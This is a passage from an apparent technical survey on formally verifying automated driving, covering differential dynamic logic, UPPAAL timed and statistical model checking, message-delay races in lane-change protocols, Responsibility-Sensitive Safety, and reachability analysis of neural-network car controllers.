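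((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*

The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the condition "safe" is true. To find a suitable condition, suppose the car accelerates for the full ε seconds and then has to brake. Compared with braking at once, it needs an additional

(A/b + 1) · (½ · A · ε² + ε · v)

metres. For B at 30 m/s, with A = 2, b = 8 and ε = 0.1, this is 3.8 m. Added to the 17.2 m from the example, B needs a gap of 21 m before it may accelerate behind E.

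A proof in dL covers all values of A, b and ε, whereas UPPAAL checks one set of values at a time. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses this generality to cover many implementations of a controller that keeps a car in its lane with one proof. The paper compares several versions of the decision logic and finds that small changes can create dangerous edge cases.

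Loos, Platzer and Nistor's *Adaptive Cruise Control* applied dL in 2011 to cars that coordinate their speeds. According to Symbolaris' *Verified Distributed Adaptive Cruise Control*, the proof guarantees that any number of cars avoid collisions, even when new cars enter the lane from a slip road or a neighbouring lane. The guarantee covers the moment when E moves in ahead of B, which the hand proof of the protocol handles only by assuming premise A2.

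A proof in dL takes more effort than a query in UPPAAL because a person has to guide it. The theorem prover for dL, KeYmaera X, automates only some steps, such as solving differential equations and simplifying arithmetic. The proof is also about equations, and a real car may brake less well than they predict. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses this for part of the driving software Autoware by adding runtime monitoring. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the prover to verify a neural network that controls a car on a motorway.

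### Computing sets of reachable states

Reachability tools for hybrid automata explore sets of states, much as UPPAAL does with zones. Doyen and colleagues compare this to a numerical simulation that follows whole sets instead of single states. For realistic dynamics, a tool can only approximate these sets. The system is safe if each approximation contains every state in the set it stands for and none includes a collision state. The procedure may never finish, so tools often limit the number of jumps, and the computation needed grows steeply with the number of continuous variables.

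The direction of the approximation matters when a car has to reach a goal as well as avoid a collision. *pyspect* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates its toolbox on an overtaking manoeuvre. The slow vehicle occupies a zone 40 units long that moves at speed 16. The overtaking car has to stay out of this zone until it is back in the right-hand lane ahead of the zone. The tool works backwards from that goal and computes the states from which some choice of controls succeeds within a time limit.

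If the computed set is too small, the car will miss some chances to overtake, and if it is too large, it includes states from which overtaking is impossible. The risk is greatest in a specification that combines several sets, because "not" turns a set that is too large into one that is too small. pyspect therefore tracks whether each approximation may be too large or too small, and checks that the approximations are compatible before computing anything.

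### Dividing the road into cells

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, March 2026) builds on ideas from MLSL but takes a coarser approach, dividing the road into a grid of cells and time into steps. Each car occupies one cell. Formulas can refer to the next cell in each of four directions, to later steps, and to named cars or remembered positions. "Hybrid" in the title refers to this use of names, not to differential equations.

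The model checker searches for traces, sequences of grid positions up to a set length, that satisfy a formula. The simplest of its three algorithms generates every trace and tests each one. Another discards states that break a general assumption before it builds any traces. The third, the motion algorithm, also uses rules about how each car can move from one step to the next. With two cars on a grid of 5 × 3 cells, there are 15¹⁰ traces of length five, or about 577 billion, but at most 57,600 remain if each car can only stay where it is or advance one cell at each step.

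Tulcan and colleagues tested the algorithms on scenarios such as following, overtaking and joining a platoon, with a ten-minute limit per test. When one car followed another along a single 9-cell lane, the simplest algorithm took about 21 times as long as the motion algorithm. Only the motion algorithm finished on an 18-cell lane. It offered no advantage in a scenario where a car avoids a hazard, because the formula did not specify which cells contained hazards. On a grid of 2 × 2 cells, all three algorithms had to examine 16,843,008 traces.

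They propose the method for generating test cases and high-level plans, which it suits better than proving safety. Their safety formula requires that two cars never occupy the same cell. Two cars driving side by side could swap lanes in a single step without breaking that rule, although on a road they would collide halfway. A grid model can guarantee safety only if it counts every cell a car touches between steps. Cars in neighbouring cells would also need enough distance to brake, which this formula does not require.

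### Estimating how likely a collision is

Statistical model checking avoids the undecidability of hybrid automata by simulating many random runs, rather than searching every run, and counting how many have a given property. UPPAAL SMC, an extension of UPPAAL, does this for models whose variables can follow differential equations, as *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2012) explains. Each automaton draws a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay acts first. By default, the delay follows a uniform distribution if the automaton's current location has a time limit and an exponential one otherwise.

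UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* gives the example `Pr[<=100] (<> Train.Cross)`, which estimates the probability that a train reaches a crossing within 100 time units. For lane changes, an engineer could use the query `Pr[<=60] (<> Observer1.unsafe)`.

Kang, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Vehicle System*, applied the tool to a small robot car that reads traffic signs. One of their queries is

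Pr[<=3000] ([] Stop.totallystop imply (FLS == FRS and RLS == RRS and FLS == RLS))

One query estimates the probability that, over 3,000 time units, all four wheels have the same speed whenever the car is at a standstill. Other queries compare two probabilities, test a probability against a threshold, or estimate the largest value of a variable. The simulations revealed a fault that a timed automaton without wheel speeds could not have shown. When the car met a stop sign while turning left, it had already sped up its right wheels for the turn, so when it braked, the left wheels stopped while the right ones were still turning.

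Random simulation can also help with the livelock in which A and B take turns blocking each other. In the example with t_w = 2, each car waits between 1 and 4 time units before it claims the lane again. It blocks its rival only if it returns before the rival's check, which is at most 2 time units away. If the waiting time is uniformly distributed, this happens with a probability of at most one third, so ten blocked attempts in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 59,049. Under this assumption, the run that refutes A<> has probability zero.

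The user chooses a margin of error ε and a probability α that the estimate misses by more than that. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that UPPAAL SMC computes the number of runs from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. In its usual form, this is

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

| Margin of error ε | Runs needed for α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
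| 0.001 | about 1.84 million |

These numbers do not depend on the complexity of the model, which is a great advantage when the property is common. The method works badly for collisions because they are rare. Suppose one lane change in a million ends in a crash. There is a 98% chance of seeing no crash at all in 18,445 simulations, and the resulting estimate, a probability between 0 and 0.01, would be compatible with one crash in every hundred lane changes. It takes about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one crash, and about 384 million to estimate the probability to within a tenth of its value. An exhaustive search of a timed automaton would find the crash however improbable it was, provided the model contained it.

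*UPPAAL-SMC* (2012) already listed this weakness as a particular challenge. A common response is importance sampling, in which the simulator makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the simulator multiplies the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000. That would raise a probability of one in a million to about one in 330, but only for collisions that the simulator can predict. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) instead simulate the building blocks of traffic scenarios separately and combine the estimates, so they do not have to repeat the shared parts for every combination.

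Even an accurate estimate applies only to the simulated traffic. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulated rate could be anywhere from 2.9 percentage points below the real one to 0.6 above it, so the data do not show that the two rates agree to within the example's tolerance of 2 points. This calculation uses a normal approximation that becomes inaccurate for very rare events, and collisions are rarer than near misses.

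### Clock drift and sampling delay

The clocks of a timed automaton all run at exactly the same rate, and a controller can act at the instant a condition becomes true. Suppose two cars share a stretch of lane by the clock, with A leaving before 10 seconds have passed and B entering after 10 seconds. UPPAAL would confirm that they are never in the stretch together. But if A's clock runs 0.01% slow, they may overlap by a millisecond, or by more than a third of a second if they last synchronised their clocks an hour ago. A safety result is robust if it still holds after the engineer slightly loosens every condition in the model. The result for these two cars is not robust, but it would be if B waited until 11 seconds and the cars synchronised their clocks regularly.

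Rectangular automata can represent a drifting clock as a variable whose rate lies between, say, 0.9999 and 1.0001. Because this interval never changes, the problem remains decidable as long as the model does not compare clocks that drift differently.

The collision result for LCP hardly depends on clocks, because the condition for reserving a lane is pc rather than a time. But it does depend on current information, and a real controller might check the road only every tenth of a second. If A and B claim the same lane almost simultaneously, each may check before the other's claim is visible, and both may reserve it.

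The waiting time t_w, which Schwammberger added to prevent livelocks, also protects against this. Suppose each claim becomes visible to the other car after at most δ seconds. A can miss B's claim only if B made it less than δ seconds before A reserves the lane. By then A has held its own claim for at least t_w, so if δ is no longer than t_w, A claimed first. By the same argument, B can miss A's claim only if B claimed first. They cannot both have claimed first, so at least one car notices the conflict and withdraws. The original LCP has no such wait, so any delay can be enough for both cars to reserve the same space.

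## Sensors, messages and drivers outside the protocol

In the model with perfect knowledge, a car that checks a gap knows every nearby car's claim and safety envelope at that instant. Real cars learn about each other through sensors, indicators and radio messages, which can be late or wrong, and many other cars have human drivers. The safety theorem does not cover such traffic unless the protocol changes or another assumption replaces the one that fails.

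### What a car cannot see

If a sensor misplaces each end of a car by at most e metres, the controller can keep its checks valid by extending every interval it perceives by e metres at both ends. Extending the intervals does not help if the sensor misses a car altogether, and sensors cannot measure another car's braking distance or its driver's plans.

On a motorway, a helper car supplies the missing braking distance. *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (Schwammberger, 2017) extends this idea to intersections. There, a car on another road may be too close to the crossing to stop, even though its body has not reached it. Car E therefore looks along all the roads that meet there, claims the parts of the crossing it needs, and broadcasts a request. A car in or near the crossing answers yes only if its own claims and reservations leave those parts free. After answering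 yes, it rejects conflicting requests from other cars, as on the motorway.

E waits for a time t_w, which is longer than any reply should take, and then compares the cars that replied yes with the cars its sensors detect. It enters only if every detected car that matters has replied yes. A single refusal or missing reply makes it withdraw. The design still depends on the sensors, because E does not wait for a reply from a car it has not detected. Schwammberger did not model human drivers and left the safety proof to later work.

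### Two reservations within one message delay

Hilscher and colleagues assume that a message reaches every car in view the moment it is sent, and that a car can check a gap and reserve it in a single instant. Suppose instead that cars announce claims and reservations by radio and a message takes up to 100 ms to arrive. Cars A and B drive on either side of an empty lane and run the original LCP, which does not make them wait.

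| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claims lane 1 |
| 20 | A finds no conflict and reserves lane 1 |
| 50 | B, which has received nothing from A, claims lane 1 |
| 70 | B finds no conflict and reserves lane 1 |
| 100 | A's claim reaches B |

From 70 ms on, both cars hold the same stretch of road. The UPPAAL model of LCP cannot produce this run, because all its cars read the same array of claims. To include it, the modeller gives each car its own copy of the other cars' claims and adds an automaton for each radio link. The link from A to B has a clock z that counts milliseconds:

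| Location | Invariant | Edge out | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | none | to Transit, when A claims a lane | none | Resets z |
| Transit | z ≤ 100 | to Idle | z ≥ 20 | Enters A's claim in B's copy |

UPPAAL then explores every delay between 20 and 100 ms. A second edge from Transit to Idle that leaves B's copy unchanged would represent a lost message.

As with sampling delay, the waiting time t_w removes this race, but in such a model it must be strictly longer than the longest message delay. If both are 100 ms and both cars claim the lane at time 0, the messages can arrive at 100 ms, just as the cars check. The automata may perform both checks before receiving the messages, and both cars then reserve the lane. A wait of 101 ms prevents this because the messages arrive before the checks.

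Another solution is a confirmation round, in which A may reserve the lane only after B has agreed. In the example, each car receives the other's request while holding its own claim, so both refuse and withdraw. They do not collide, but they could repeat this forever. A tie-break solves that, for instance by letting the claim with the earlier time stamp win and using the cars' registration numbers if the stamps are equal. B then withdraws its claim and replies yes, and A has its answer within 200 ms. If the cars' clocks disagree, the car that claimed later may win, but both cannot win, because they compare the same two time stamps. A tie-break without a wait or a confirmation round would not prevent the collision, since a car cannot apply it before it knows about the other claim.

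### Lost and outdated messages

If a car changes lanes whenever it receives no objection within a set time, a lost objection can cause a collision, however long the wait. Requiring confirmation before the lane change avoids this, because a lost message then only keeps the car in its lane.

Confirmations can also arrive too late. Zheng, Lin and colleagues examine this in *Delay-Aware Design, Analysis and Verification of Intelligent Intersection Management*, for intersections where a central manager tells vehicles when they may cross. In one of their examples, the manager confirms the first vehicle at 1 second, but the message takes 4 seconds to arrive, and by then the manager has confirmed a second vehicle. If the first vehicle acts on the old message, both may enter the intersection. If the manager instead waits until the first vehicle has entered, one lost confirmation can block the intersection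 permanently. A vehicle whose request is lost could also wait forever.

Zheng and colleagues solve these problems with three time limits. Every message expires after a set time. A vehicle resends its request if it has had no answer after more than twice that time. The manager keeps the crossing free until the confirmed vehicle's deadline for entering has passed, and uses cameras or other sensors to check whether it entered. They checked safety and liveness in UPPAAL for a crossing with one lane from each of four directions. Their liveness guarantee holds only if message delays have an upper limit.

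### VerifCar

Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel (2019) used UPPAAL to study how delays affect cars that accelerate and brake. Their framework, *VERIFCAR*, assumes perfect sensors, but a car can learn another car's planned trajectory only from a message. Each car makes a decision every 100 ms and broadcasts its trajectory, which arrives after a delay within a given range. In the published automaton, the shortest and longest delays are swapped. The invariant allows waiting only until the shortest delay, but the guard allows the message to arrive only after the longest, so the model would reach a state where time cannot advance. The results show that the model UPPAAL ran did not have this mistake.

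The test road is 500 m long and has two lanes and a slip road. In the first scenario, A drives at 20 m/s, B approaches from behind at 35 m/s, and C joins from the slip road at 28.2 m/s. Arcile and colleagues measure danger by the time to collision, which is the time two cars would take to touch if neither changed speed or direction. They use a series of reachability queries in UPPAAL to find the lowest value on any run.

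| Message delay | Lowest time to collision for A and B | Time to explore all states |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 ms | 2.90 s | 4 s |
| 30 to 40 ms | 1.03 s | 11 s |
| 0 to 90 ms | 1.03 s | 53 s |

An uncertainty of only 10 ms in the message delay makes the worst run much more dangerous, because it can change the order of messages and decisions. For example, B first decides at 70 ms and A at 100 ms. With a delay of 30 to 40 ms, B's message arrives between 100 and 110 ms, so A may or may not know B's plan when it decides. With a fixed delay of 40 ms, the message always arrives after A has decided. A simulation with only the fixed delay would miss the run with 1.03 seconds.

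Faulty radios were worse. When B could not receive messages, it collided with A on every run, although its sensors still showed exactly where A was. Increasing the sideways safety distance from 0.5 to 1 m prevented this. When B could not transmit, it collided with C on some runs, and the cars needed a sideways distance of 1.6 m to avoid that. At this distance, neither B nor C managed to overtake the slow car A.

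In a second scenario, a fast car could ask a slower one to postpone its lane change. A and B could then collide if the clocks of A, B and C started at 70, 30 and 0 ms, but not if they started at 0, 30 and 70 ms. The collisions come from faults in a decision algorithm that Arcile and colleagues wrote to demonstrate the framework and do not recommend for real cars.

The number of possible orders of events affected the running time more than the number of cars did. UPPAAL took at most 167 seconds without negotiation, even with five extra cars, but with negotiation it took 379 seconds for three cars and up to 1,798 seconds for five. Doubling the decision rate to 20 per second increased the time for the three-car negotiation from about 6 minutes to more than 8 hours.

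Arcile, Klaudel and Devillers (2019) later developed a search method for such models in *Dynamic exploration of multi-agent systems with timed periodic tasks*. Every car repeats a fixed cycle and the cars keep moving forward, so no run visits the same state twice. The search can therefore follow the most dangerous-looking runs first, without storing every state it has visited. They compared it with UPPAAL on three VerifCar models:

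| States in the model | UPPAAL, all states | New method, all states, breadth first | New method, all states, depth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,751 | 5 s | 10.8 s | 11 s |
| 52,732 | 36 s | 52.1 s | 71 s |
| 285,944 | 379 s | 420 s | 667 s |

In the largest model, the guided search found a collision between A and B in 13 seconds, whereas UPPAAL took about 106 seconds to build the states before it could answer. To prove that no collision exists, the new method has to explore the whole state space, and UPPAAL is faster at this. The new method does not print a trace, but it accepts nested queries, which UPPAAL does not.

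### Drivers who follow no protocol

A human driver does not broadcast claims or answer requests. E can never move in ahead of such a driver if it treats silence as refusal, but treating silence as consent is unsafe because the driver may be about to enter the same gap. In mixed traffic, the controller therefore needs some other assumption about what drivers do.

A safety guarantee has to assume some limits on what other drivers do. Suppose E is in the middle lane with cars ahead, behind and on both sides, and the driver on its left steers into it. E cannot escape. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, use this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to show that absolute safety is impossible. They add that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. In terms of timed games, a controller has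 no winning strategy against an opponent who may do anything.

Physical limits on the other cars narrow down their future positions only for a short time. If a driver may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s², the car's possible positions cover 5 m of road after one second and 45 m after three, as long as it has not stopped. A controller that avoided all these positions would soon have no gap left to enter.

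### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose narrower limits, based on what a careful driver may reasonably expect of others. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, among them that a car must not hit another from behind and must not cut in recklessly. For the first of these, they calculate the gap that a rear car at speed v_r has to keep from a front car at speed v_f:

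d_min = max(0, v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max))

Here ρ is the rear driver's response time and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

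Suppose a human drives B at 30 m/s behind E at 25 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². B needs 30 + 1 + 128 m to stop and E needs 39.1 m, so the safe gap is 119.9 m. If B is an automated car with ρ = 0.1 s and b_min = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 21 m, the same as in the dL calculation.

When the gap falls below d_min, B may keep driving for ρ seconds, accelerating at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or B has stopped. The proof that B never hits E is an induction from one safe moment to the next. When the gap reaches d_min, it is just long enough for B to respond this way without hitting E, even if E brakes at b_max. If E cuts in closer than d_min, this step of the proof fails, so RSS needs a separate rule against reckless cutting in.

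The formula also requires b_min to be no greater than b_max, a condition that appears only in its proof. If an engineer expects E to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and lets the automated B brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero, even though B is 5 m/s faster and would hit E at once.

B can apply the rule to each car around it separately and obey the strictest result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

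RSS makes weaker assumptions about other drivers than the claim-and-reserve protocol does. B will not hit E from behind as long as E never reverses or brakes harder than b_max, whatever software or person is driving E. But ruling out all collisions requires every road user to follow the rules, as *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS in separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

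One objection is that B cannot know how hard E can brake. A higher b_max makes the assumption safer but B's driving more cautious. With no limit on E's braking, B would need 159 m in the example and would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. The claim-and-reserve protocol relies on this extreme assumption, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set different values for human drivers, automated cars and slippery roads. That would settle who is responsible for a crash, but B would still hit a car that braked harder than the official limit.

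A car that obeys RSS may still be in a crash that someone else causes. Critics can object to this, but no car can prevent every such crash. Test driving cannot provide the missing proof of safety, because showing a fatality rate of one in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every change to the software. This is a good argument for explicit rules, but it does not show that the limits RSS sets match how people drive.

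The formula also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a car has two independent sensing systems, one can still work when the other fails, so about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough for validation. If each system fails in one hour out of 31,600, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation requires independent failures, so it does not hold if fog blinds both systems at once.

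### Assumptions and guarantees

The results for RSS and for the protocol both have the logical form of assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that a component keeps a guarantee G on every run, at least until an assumption A about its surroundings first fails. If A never fails, G always holds. The proof does not cover what happens after A fails.

UPPAAL can check this form directly. The engineer adds a variable, broken, and an observer that sets it to true for good when an assumption fails, for instance when a message takes longer than 100 ms. The query is

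A[] (Observer1.unsafe imply broken)

The query is true if no collision happens before an assumption fails. It is informative only if the model allows late messages. If an invariant such as z ≤ 100 excludes them, the assumption that messages arrive on time is part of the model and does not appear in the result.

Assumptions also make it possible to verify a large system in parts. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) first checks a vehicle's decision-making program in an environment without time limits, where a message that should arrive within 3 time units is only assumed to arrive eventually. This environment is an abstraction of the real one, so a safety result proved in it also holds in the real one. The paper then uses UPPAAL to check the timing of the whole system, replacing each decision-making program with a simple automaton.

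On the road, someone has to find out whether the assumptions are true. A car can notice some failures early enough to react, but not others:

| Assumption | What can break it | When the car can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive within 100 ms | A congested radio channel | When a late message arrives; the car can then stop changing lanes |
| Nearby cars answer requests | A human driver or a broken radio | Before it reserves a lane |
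| Sensors detect every nearby car | Fog or a blocked view | Only if another sensor detects the car |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than b_max | Unusually strong brakes, or a crash | When the car ahead is already braking too hard |
| Drivers signal before they change lanes | A careless driver | When the other car is already moving across |

Where the warning comes too late, engineers have to measure beforehand how often the assumption fails. If the proof is correct and covers every kind of collision, the probability of a collision is at most the probability that at least one assumption fails. But to show from driving data alone that an assumption fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need an amount of driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider impractical. For braking, engineers can instead use a physical limit, such as the grip of the tyres, and accept longer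 gaps between vehicles, but there is no such limit for whether a driver will signal.

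## Controllers that were learned from data

An engineer can copy LCP into UPPAAL because its designers wrote it as locations, guards and resets. Many driving systems use neural networks instead. A neural network computes its output through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A training program sets the weights, either from recorded examples or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts the weights to earn a higher reward.

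How much of the car a timed automaton can still describe depends on what the network does:

| Task of the network | What a timed automaton can represent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detects other cars for a hand-written protocol | The whole protocol, and an assumed limit on detection errors | Whether real errors stay within that limit |
| Chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes | The manoeuvres, their time limits and the rules around them | Which manoeuvre the network chooses in which traffic |
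| Sets steering and acceleration | Phases that an engineer defines from outside, such as "between lanes" | The car's motion and the network's response to it |
| Turns camera images into a trajectory | The timing of the computation, and a separate check of the trajectory | Nearly everything that determines where the car goes |

In the claim-and-reserve protocol, LCP leaves open when a car claims a lane and which one. A network that only chooses manoeuvres can therefore make this choice without affecting the collision proof, as long as LCP's guards control every reservation. Liveness can still fail, because the network may never claim a lane. If the network also decides when to move across, a model that allows every choice contains collisions, so the engineer has to find out which choices the network makes.

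### How driving systems use networks

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes planners in which one component picks a manoeuvre, sometimes with a finite state machine, and another computes the exact trajectory. In one such planner, the state machine disables overtaking when the car detects a no-passing zone. A timed automaton could represent that state machine almost directly.

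Waymo, which operates a driverless ride service, uses larger models that handle more of the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two input components. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for fast reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory. Waymo can train all these parts together, so an error in the trajectory can change weights even in the parts that process sensor data. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

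The model also outputs objects and road layout explicitly, and a separate onboard component checks each trajectory against constraints that include physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this component non-negotiable, and argues that the decisions of a network that goes straight from pixels to steering commands are hard to understand. But Waymo describes the checking component as AI-based too, so proving the car safe would also require verifying the checker.

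Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticised competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo may differ less from these competitors than his criticism suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains the model in its commercial fleet end to end, as Tesla does. Waymo's published design differs in its explicit list of objects and its separate check.

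The list of objects is the part that is useful for model checking, because an engineer can use it to state that a planned trajectory must not enter another car's braking distance. But Waymo describes no stages of claiming and reserving space like LCP's.

### Why an engineer cannot transcribe a network

LCP has four locations because a lane change in that design has four stages. A feedforward network, the simplest kind of neural network, performs the same arithmetic on every input and stores nothing between decisions, so it has no locations or clocks to copy into a model. If its decision should depend on how long the indicator has been on, another program has to measure that time and supply it as an input. Some networks carry numbers from one decision to the next, but these numbers aren't labelled to show which of them mean "waiting for a gap".

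A ReLU neuron in a neural network is either off, with output zero, or on, and for any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The conditions for switching between combinations resemble guards, but they are inequalities on weighted sums of distances and speeds, whereas the guards of a timed automaton compare clocks with whole numbers. There can also be far too many combinations, up to 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 neurons.

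### Tables and decision trees

One substitute is to record what the network does over a finite grid. Suppose the network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating, based on the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. If the engineer divides each input into 100 intervals, the grid has a million cells. A table can store an action for each cell, and the guards of a UPPAAL model can look it up. Adding the distances and speeds of three more cars as inputs would increase the table to 10¹⁸ cells.

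A sound model has to allow every action the network takes anywhere in a cell. Testing one point per cell is not enough, because the network may brake at the centre and accelerate in a corner. The model also has to include a transition to every cell the car could enter next, as with the abstractions of a car's motion.

Another substitute is a decision tree, a series of simple tests such as "is the gap below 20 m?" that ends in an action. A program can build one by imitating the network's choices on many examples. The tests resemble guards, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that verification methods exist for decision trees as well as for networks. But a proof about the tree applies to the network only where the two agree. If they agree on 99% of decisions and the car decides ten times a second, they may differ 360 times an hour, possibly in the rare situations where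 a wrong choice causes a crash. If the tree drives well enough, the engineer can avoid this problem by installing it in the car instead of the network.

### Bounding the outputs of a network

To find out what a network can do anywhere in a cell, a tool calculates bounds on its outputs for a whole set of inputs. Suppose a car's gap is s metres too short, and a network with two ReLU neurons computes its braking rate in m/s² as

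max(0, s) − max(0, s − 4).

The car brakes harder the more distance is missing, up to 4 m/s². For s between 0 and 8, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 8 and the second's between 0 and 4. Subtracting these intervals gives a braking rate between −4 and 8. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, since −4 would mean the car accelerates.

The bounds are loose because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same s. Splitting the interval at s = 4 fixes this. Below 4, the second neuron is off and the rate is s. Above 4, both neurons are on and the rate is s − (s − 4) = 4. Together, these give the exact range, 0 to 4. Tools apply this idea, called branch and bound, to larger networks. They calculate linear bounds, which preserve some of the dependence between neurons, and split a case only if its bounds are too loose to give an answer. In the worst case, the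 number of splits grows exponentially, and the general problem is NP-complete.

Bounds on a single decision may be enough to verify a property of the action itself. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, for example, used the network verifier Marabou to check a learned parking controller in three critical scenarios. To show that a car never collides, a tool must also track how each decision changes the next input.

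### Following the car and the network together

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define such a system by its next state:

x + (F(x) + B · u(x) + ε) · δ.

Here x lists the state variables, such as positions and speeds, and F describes how they change without control. u(x) is the network's output, and the matrix B determines which variables it affects. ε is a bounded disturbance and δ is the time step. The system is safe over T steps if every starting state leads to the goal at some step and no run enters a forbidden state at any step.

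A tool starts with a box of possible states, bounds the network's output over that box, and calculates a box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each step. The boxes tend to become too large because a box records the range of each variable but not how the variables depend on each other. For instance, it may combine the shortest gap with the highest speed although no run has both at once. When this makes a check fail, Akinwande and colleagues carry linear formulas across several steps instead of starting from a new box each time.

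A yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. Three of the benchmarks resemble driving. In one, a cruise controller follows a car that starts to brake; in another, a car steers to a target; and in the third, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, with either of two networks. The last four columns give the seconds each tool took to verify the property.

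| Benchmark | Layers × neurons | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Steering to a target | 1 × 500 | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Robot, standard network | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | – | Not verified |
| Robot, robust network | 2 × 64 | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |

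These proofs cover whole ranges of starting states, but the ranges are narrow. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead starts 79 to 100 m away and brakes at about 2 m/s². After 5 seconds, the car ahead is still moving at about 23 m/s. The result therefore does not cover a full stop or a car that cuts in 15 m ahead. In the steering benchmark, the car starts within a square 0.05 units wide.

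None of the 12 benchmarks is a lane change in traffic. A simple version would need about 12 state variables, four for the car and two (position and speed) for each of four neighbours. CORA verified one benchmark of that size, a quadrotor, in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took nearly an hour, and JuliaReach could verify the benchmark only for a much smaller range of starting states. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons. The four tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several benchmarks.

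The result of verification also depends on how often the network updates its output. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified a pendulum-balancing controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax models the network as updating continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates the requirement.

Akinwande and colleagues applied their tool, CLIPPER, to discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. It verified six of the eight instances whose requirements can be met, including cruise control, which took half a second. But the verification covers the car's state only at each time step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m between them.

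Research of this kind is still a small part of the field. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, 2025) found 181 relevant papers published between 2007 and 2024, of which 31 dealt with robots that had a learned component.

### A proof without a time limit

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* removes the time limit by splitting the verification into two steps. First, a proof in differential dynamic logic determines which actions are safe in which states. The tool NCubeV then searches for a state in which the network chooses an unsafe action. The study covers a car in a single lane, where the network chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

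Take B at 30 m/s behind E at 25 m/s again. Both can brake at 8 m/s², B can accelerate at 2 m/s², and B makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. The proof's conditions then allow the following actions:

| Gap | Actions allowed for B |
|---|---|
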